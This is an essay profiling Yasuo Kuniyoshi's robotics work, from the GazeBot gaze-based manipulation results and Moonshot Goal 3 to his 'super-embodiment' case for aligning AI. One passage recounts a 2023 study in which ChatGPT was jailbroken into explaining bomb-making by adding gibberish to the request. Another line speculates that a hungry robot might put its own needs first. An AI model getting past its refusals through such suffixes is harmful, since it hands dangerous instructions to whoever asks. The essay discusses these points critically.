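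GazeBot divides each step of a task into a rough reach and a precise action. The researchers call the boundary a bottleneck and find it from the demonstrations. They train a network to predict the arm's movements from the cube alone, which works badly until the hand or the object it holds comes into view. The point where the predictions improve marks the bottleneck. To work out where the hand should be at that point, GazeBot calculates:

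bottleneck position = gaze position + learned offset

Suppose the hand should stop 10 centimetres above a pen before grasping it. If someone moves the pen 20 centimetres to the right, the gaze position moves with it and the offset stays the same, so the hand goes to the correct place even if no demonstration included that position. The hand follows a smooth curve there, then performs the learned precise action.

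Takizawa and colleagues trained the system on about 100 demonstrations of each task. They compared it with ACT, a widely used imitation-learning method, and with DAA, the laboratory's earlier gaze method. The figures below are success rates for the complete task, first under conditions like those in training and then with the objects or arms starting in unfamiliar positions.

| Task | GazeBot | DAA | ACT |
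|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a cup | 75% → 83% | 50% → 0% | 67% → 0% |
| Open a bottle | 83% → 75% | 67% → 8% | 75% → 25% |
| Stack boxes (simulation) | 100% → 75% | 60% → 0% | 80% → 15% |

The two real tasks had only 12 trials per condition. The pen task had just one more success in unfamiliar positions, which is too small a difference to show that those positions are easier. The gaps between GazeBot and the other methods are too large to dismiss on these grounds.

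Gaze alone does not explain GazeBot's results, since DAA also uses gaze and did worse than ACT under unfamiliar conditions. Replacing the three-dimensional cube with a flat image patch cut GazeBot's success with the pen from 83% to 42% in those conditions. Giving its networks more information about the position of the arms reduced success further, to 8% in one version and zero in another. The networks had apparently come to depend on arm positions from training, and the arm often drifted back towards them.

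The bottleneck resembles the gateway in the 2004 study of getting up. In both cases, the movement can be loose on the approach but must be precise at a particular point. GazeBot learns that point from demonstrations, while Kuniyoshi's team identified the earlier one by analysing human movement.

GazeBot still needs gaze recordings for each task. It can't adjust its gaze well when something hides an object, and it has trouble fixing its gaze on a very small target, such as a needle in mid-air. It also discards the wide, blurred peripheral view that Kim and colleagues had used for fast movements, which Takizawa and colleagues list as a limitation.

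Other groups now use gaze too. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cites several of the Tokyo papers and applies human gaze to models that turn images and verbal instructions into robot movements. *GazeAct* (2026) provides a dataset of manipulation tasks labelled with human gaze, which could reduce how much data other laboratories need to record themselves.

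## The AI Center, the Moonshot programme and his public views on AI

Besides running his own laboratory, Kuniyoshi has directed the University of Tokyo's Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center (the AI Center) since 2016. The university announced the centre at a press conference on 26 September that year (AI Center, 2016). The centre aims to go beyond the limits of current AI and build a new science of human and artificial intelligence that benefits people, according to its statement of purpose, *About us*. It belongs to no single faculty and draws on disciplines from engineering to the humanities.

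Much of the AI Center's work has little to do with embodiment. Between 2019 and 2022 it promoted short projects in which researchers from other fields tried AI on their own problems. The University of Tokyo's *AI Interdisciplinary Research Projects* lists work on manga, the prediction of aneurysms, the redesign of political systems, and a drone that searches for smells using a model of an insect's brain. The centre's *Research and Education* page lists funding from the education ministry, a state technology agency and donors including the chip maker NVIDIA.

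The AI Center has also been a partner of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large American technology companies founded in 2016 to discuss the responsible use of AI. The Partnership's older website lists the centre among its non-profit partners, but the entry contains only the centre's statement of purpose and no examples of joint work.

### Moonshot Goal 3

The Moonshot programme has ten long-term goals, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) runs Goal 3, which covers robots. Each goal has a program director, who selects project managers with the help of outside experts. The managers then refine their plans, and JST (2026) requires the director to approve them before a project can start. Kuniyoshi adds in *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy* that the director works out milestones and budgets with the managers, encourages them to cooperate or compete, and may revise their plans at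 a review in 2028.

Kuniyoshi took over on 1 December 2025 from Toshio Fukuda, a roboticist and emeritus professor at Nagoya University. Three days earlier, the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation had agreed to continue Goal 3 for a second five years with new targets. In a July presentation named after the goal, *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*, Kuniyoshi (2026) quotes the council's reasons. American and Chinese developers had begun connecting generative AI to humanoids and testing the robots in factories and warehouses. The council wanted Goal 3 to focus on general-purpose humanoids because people have built tools and workplaces to suit the human body.

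The second phase runs from 2026 to 2030. By its end, the programme should have a prototype humanoid that can complete a series of tasks in a particular kind of workplace, with some human help, and cope when things change. The prototype should also be good enough to attract private investors. Kuniyoshi's policy document gives the example of dressing a person, in which the robot would have to fetch the clothes from a drawer, spread them out, undo the buttons, help the person into them and fasten them again. It would also have to manage if a sleeve was inside out or the clothes were not where expected. He told applicants that training a robot at length to perform specific actions would not be enough.

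The call for projects drew 53 applications, and Kuniyoshi and the outside experts chose 14.

| Type of project | Chosen | Maximum direct budget for each |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated: a complete robot, body and intelligence together | 3 | 3 billion yen over five years |
| Specialised: either the body or the intelligence | 4 | 1 billion yen over five years |
| Elemental: new ideas at an early stage | 7 | 100 million yen over about three years |

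If every project received its maximum funding, the total would be 13.7 billion yen. Managers in their forties or younger lead more than half of the projects. Kuniyoshi chose them partly because he thinks the field in Japan has failed to hand over to a younger generation and has too few people who understand both robots and AI.

Three of the projects come close to themes in his own research:

- **AIREC**, led by Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda University, is a humanoid for care work. By 2030 it should be able to change an adult's incontinence pad, which involves turning, cleaning and dressing the person. Ogata also wants it to communicate using emotions that arise from its own body.
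- **Kento Kawaharazuka's project** is about how robots learn from others and pass on what they know. A person may guide the robot by hand, show it what to do or tell it in words, and the robot should then be able to teach other robots and people. The first target is helping with house moves in unfamiliar places. Kawaharazuka is a lecturer at the AI Center, so Kuniyoshi's own centre hosts one of the three largest projects.
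- **Takahiro Nozaki's project** at Keio University uses the forces, speeds and energy involved in touching an object to work out how hard or slippery it is and what the robot can do with it. Nozaki plans to test this in food processing, construction and daily care.

The targets for 2030 are modest compared with the 2050 goal of a robot that can do basically anything a person can. One prototype has to handle tasks from at least two workplaces, with people on hand to help. That is a sensible five-year target, but a robot could meet it and still be far from general-purpose.

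### Other posts and honours

Kuniyoshi has been an affiliate member of the university's International Research Center for Neurointelligence since 2018, and Tokyo College, another of its institutes, lists him as an affiliated member. The biography for his 2025 keynote also names him as president of the Japan Society of Developmental Neuroscience. It gives these honours, without years:

- Outstanding Paper Award, International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence
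- Gold Medal, Tokyo Techno-Forum 21
- Best paper awards, Robotics Society of Japan, which has also made him a fellow
- T.-J. Tarn Best Paper Award in Robotics, from the IEEE's ROBIO conference
- Okawa Publications Prize, Okawa Foundation

### Criticisms of existing AI

In the University of Tokyo profile, which has images dated 2017, the interviewer explains the view behind Kuniyoshi's research that existing AI can't do anything its makers did not intend. The profile's example is a self-driving car that carries on to its original destination when its passenger suddenly feels faint, unless someone has programmed it to go to a hospital. Kuniyoshi responded by studying how human behaviour arises. His ultimate aim was a robot that could understand people and talk to them naturally, based on its own experiences and bodily sensations.

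This was a fair description of AI in 2017, but it is out of date. General-purpose models with no body now do expert work in many fields, from software to mathematics. If a passenger tells such a model that they are about to faint, it can suggest a hospital even though nobody wrote a rule for that case.

Kuniyoshi's more recent criticism is narrower and has held up better. In his Goal 3 policy, he wrote that humanoids can perform specific tasks after extensive learning and adjustment, but need more of both whenever the task changes. That description fits ACT's failures in his laboratory's GazeBot tests when objects started in unfamiliar positions.

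In a 2019 paper, Kuniyoshi argued that robots and AI systems must benefit humans "with no harm or uneasiness", and that this requires combining autonomy and sociality at every level of the system. He thought programming and pre-training would not be enough, and that both qualities had to emerge as an embodied system developed.

He applied the argument to chatbots in June 2024, in slides for Japan's education ministry. The usual way to stop a chatbot giving harmful answers was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Kuniyoshi (2024), in *真に人間のためになる次世代AIへ* ("Towards next-generation AI that truly benefits people"), called this shallow, because it controls what the model produces and fails outside the range of the training data. He cited a 2023 study by Andy Zou and colleagues, in which ChatGPT refused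 to explain how to make a bomb, then complied when the researchers added apparent gibberish to the request. He added that GPT did not really understand "meaning".

The example shows that a model can behave well in ordinary cases but not when the wording is odd. Poor training would produce the same failure, so the example doesn't show that the lack of a body is to blame.

### Super-embodiment

Kuniyoshi's alternative is "super-embodiment", which he set out in a February 2024 paper in the *International Journal of Humanoid Robotics* and again in his August 2025 keynote. It extends embodiment from limbs and senses to what goes on inside the body and between people. In the keynote abstract, Kuniyoshi calls embodiment "crucial" for making AI reliable and for aligning it with humans. The argument goes roughly like this:

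1. A body's constraints give an agent's experience a structure, which agents with similar bodies share even when the details differ.
2. Limbs and senses are only part of what people have in common. They also share internal organs, metabolism, mental processes and ways of interacting with one another.
3. An AI that shared these as well could come to have human-like sensibilities, values and morals.

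Hunger illustrates why he brings in the organs. A robot can learn that people eat at midday and get irritable if they don't, but food makes no difference to the robot's own condition. If it had something like a metabolism, and running low changed what it noticed and how it acted, it would have some experience of its own to compare with a hungry person's. Kuniyoshi expects values to develop out of the body and its dealings with others, much as walking emerged in his chaos-driven robots, rather than from engineers programming in rules like "feed the hungry".

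As evidence, he cites experiments with the simulated fetus and with a model of internal organs connected to the central nervous system. According to the university's profile, he believes that sociality and awareness of the outside world gradually grow out of knowledge of one's own body. The fetus simulations support the first part of this account, since the simulated cortex learned a map of its body. But the simulation included no other people and gave the fetus nothing to value, which leaves a very large gap between learning a body map and having a reason not to hurt someone.

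### The November 2026 lecture

On 13 November 2026 Kuniyoshi gave a special lecture on physical AI at a conference of Japan's Society of Instrument and Control Engineers, held at the University of Tokyo. Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. Kazumichi Moriyama (2026) reports in *AIに「人間性」や「道徳」は宿るか、東大・國吉氏が語るフィジカルAIの未来* ("Can AI have humanity and morals?") that Kuniyoshi began by saying he was speaking as Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo and not as program director. But he drew on the programme's public material, and much of what he described was its official vision.

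In that vision, Japan would have more than twice as many humanoids as people. They would work in factories and on farms, respond to disasters, and move to wherever they were needed, an arrangement Kuniyoshi calls a "robot cloud". He said he believed large-scale use of AI robots was the only way to keep society going as the population shrinks and ages. He also wanted robots to do more than replace workers. In a woodworking shop, for example, a humanoid could assist a master craftsman, learn the craft and later teach it to newcomers.

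Japan has roughly 120 million people, so this would mean more than 240 million robots. One of the market reports used for Kuniyoshi's July presentation put worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at just under 18,000.

He also cited a forecast that the world market for humanoids would reach 8.7 trillion dollars in 2050, about three and a half times the size of today's car industry. I would not put much weight on that number, because the calculation in the July slides starts from 1.5 billion dollars in 2025 and requires average growth of 41.5% a year for 25 years. It also combines forecasts from separate reports, and the projected market jumps by 80% between 2035 and 2036, where two of them meet.

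Kuniyoshi said that Japan had little chance of winning if it competed in the same way as the United States and China. Both are far ahead in foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), reinforcement learning and simulation, and they are spending on data centres and even dedicated power plants. He said Japan should still build its own foundation models, because it might lose access to foreign ones, but that it also needed to establish strengths that others lacked, namely embodiment, cognitive development and humanity.

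According to his July presentation, American developers mostly train robots in simulation, while Chinese developers collect huge numbers of demonstrations by operating real robots remotely. Both try to build in general abilities beforehand. Goal 3 would instead have the robot learn on the spot from a small amount of data, using touch, trial and error, and a body that is safe to bump into.

This seems a reasonable bet for a country that can't outspend its rivals, and learning from little data would be valuable to anyone. The plan's weakness is that American and Chinese companies can also use the methods if they work. According to the July slides, Chinese developers are already working on touch sensors and force control. Japan's advantage would have to come from being first or from know-how in its factories and care homes that is hard to copy.

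### Does an AI need a body to share human values?

The success of general-purpose models weakens some versions of the case for embodiment more than others. In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cruz (2019) argued that AI would need a body to become fully general and adaptable, and that having a body would lead it to share the foundations of human morality: coordination, sociality and acknowledgement of shared resources. Cruz concluded that worries about AI values were overstated. The claim that AI needs a body looks much weaker now that models without bodies are so capable. If very capable AI can be built without a body, it may also lack whatever moral foundations a body would have given it.

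This is less of a problem for Kuniyoshi's argument, because he can accept that a disembodied model is clever and still deny that it shares human values. His argument depends on whether training alone can give a model those values. His 2024 slides imply that it can't, because training controls a model's output without making the model understand what the output means. But the failure he cited came from a 2023 chatbot, and better training might prevent it.

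Even if a model behaved well everywhere, Kuniyoshi could still say that it did not understand why. But good behaviour is also all that anyone could observe in a robot with artificial organs. To show that the organs matter, researchers would need to train a system with them and a system without them in the same way, and find that the one with organs behaves better in situations new to both.

I also doubt that similar bodies lead to similar values as reliably as the argument needs. People have the same organs and much the same metabolism, yet they often disagree about morals, and some are cruel. Kuniyoshi includes interaction between agents in super-embodiment, so he can say that upbringing and company matter as well, but then upbringing may account for much of the similarity in values. A metabolism could even make things worse, because a robot that can go hungry has needs of its own and may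 put them ahead of ours.

Kuniyoshi wants AI to become more like us, but *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), which also takes bodily feeling seriously, suggests that AI with values unlike ours might in some respects be more useful to society, for example by finding new forms of beauty. The paper deals with interoception, the sense of one's own internal state. It points out that the AI company Anthropic has trained models with a principle that discourages any suggestion of having a body, and raises the possibility that such training pushes AI further from people. That may be so, but a text model that claimed to have a body would be saying something false.

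He may get a chance to apply his idea. In July 2026 he asked for extra money to widen the Goal 3 portfolio. The additions he proposed included AI attuned to people's values and feelings, and a robot whose body and brain grow and change together. Both were still under discussion at the time.
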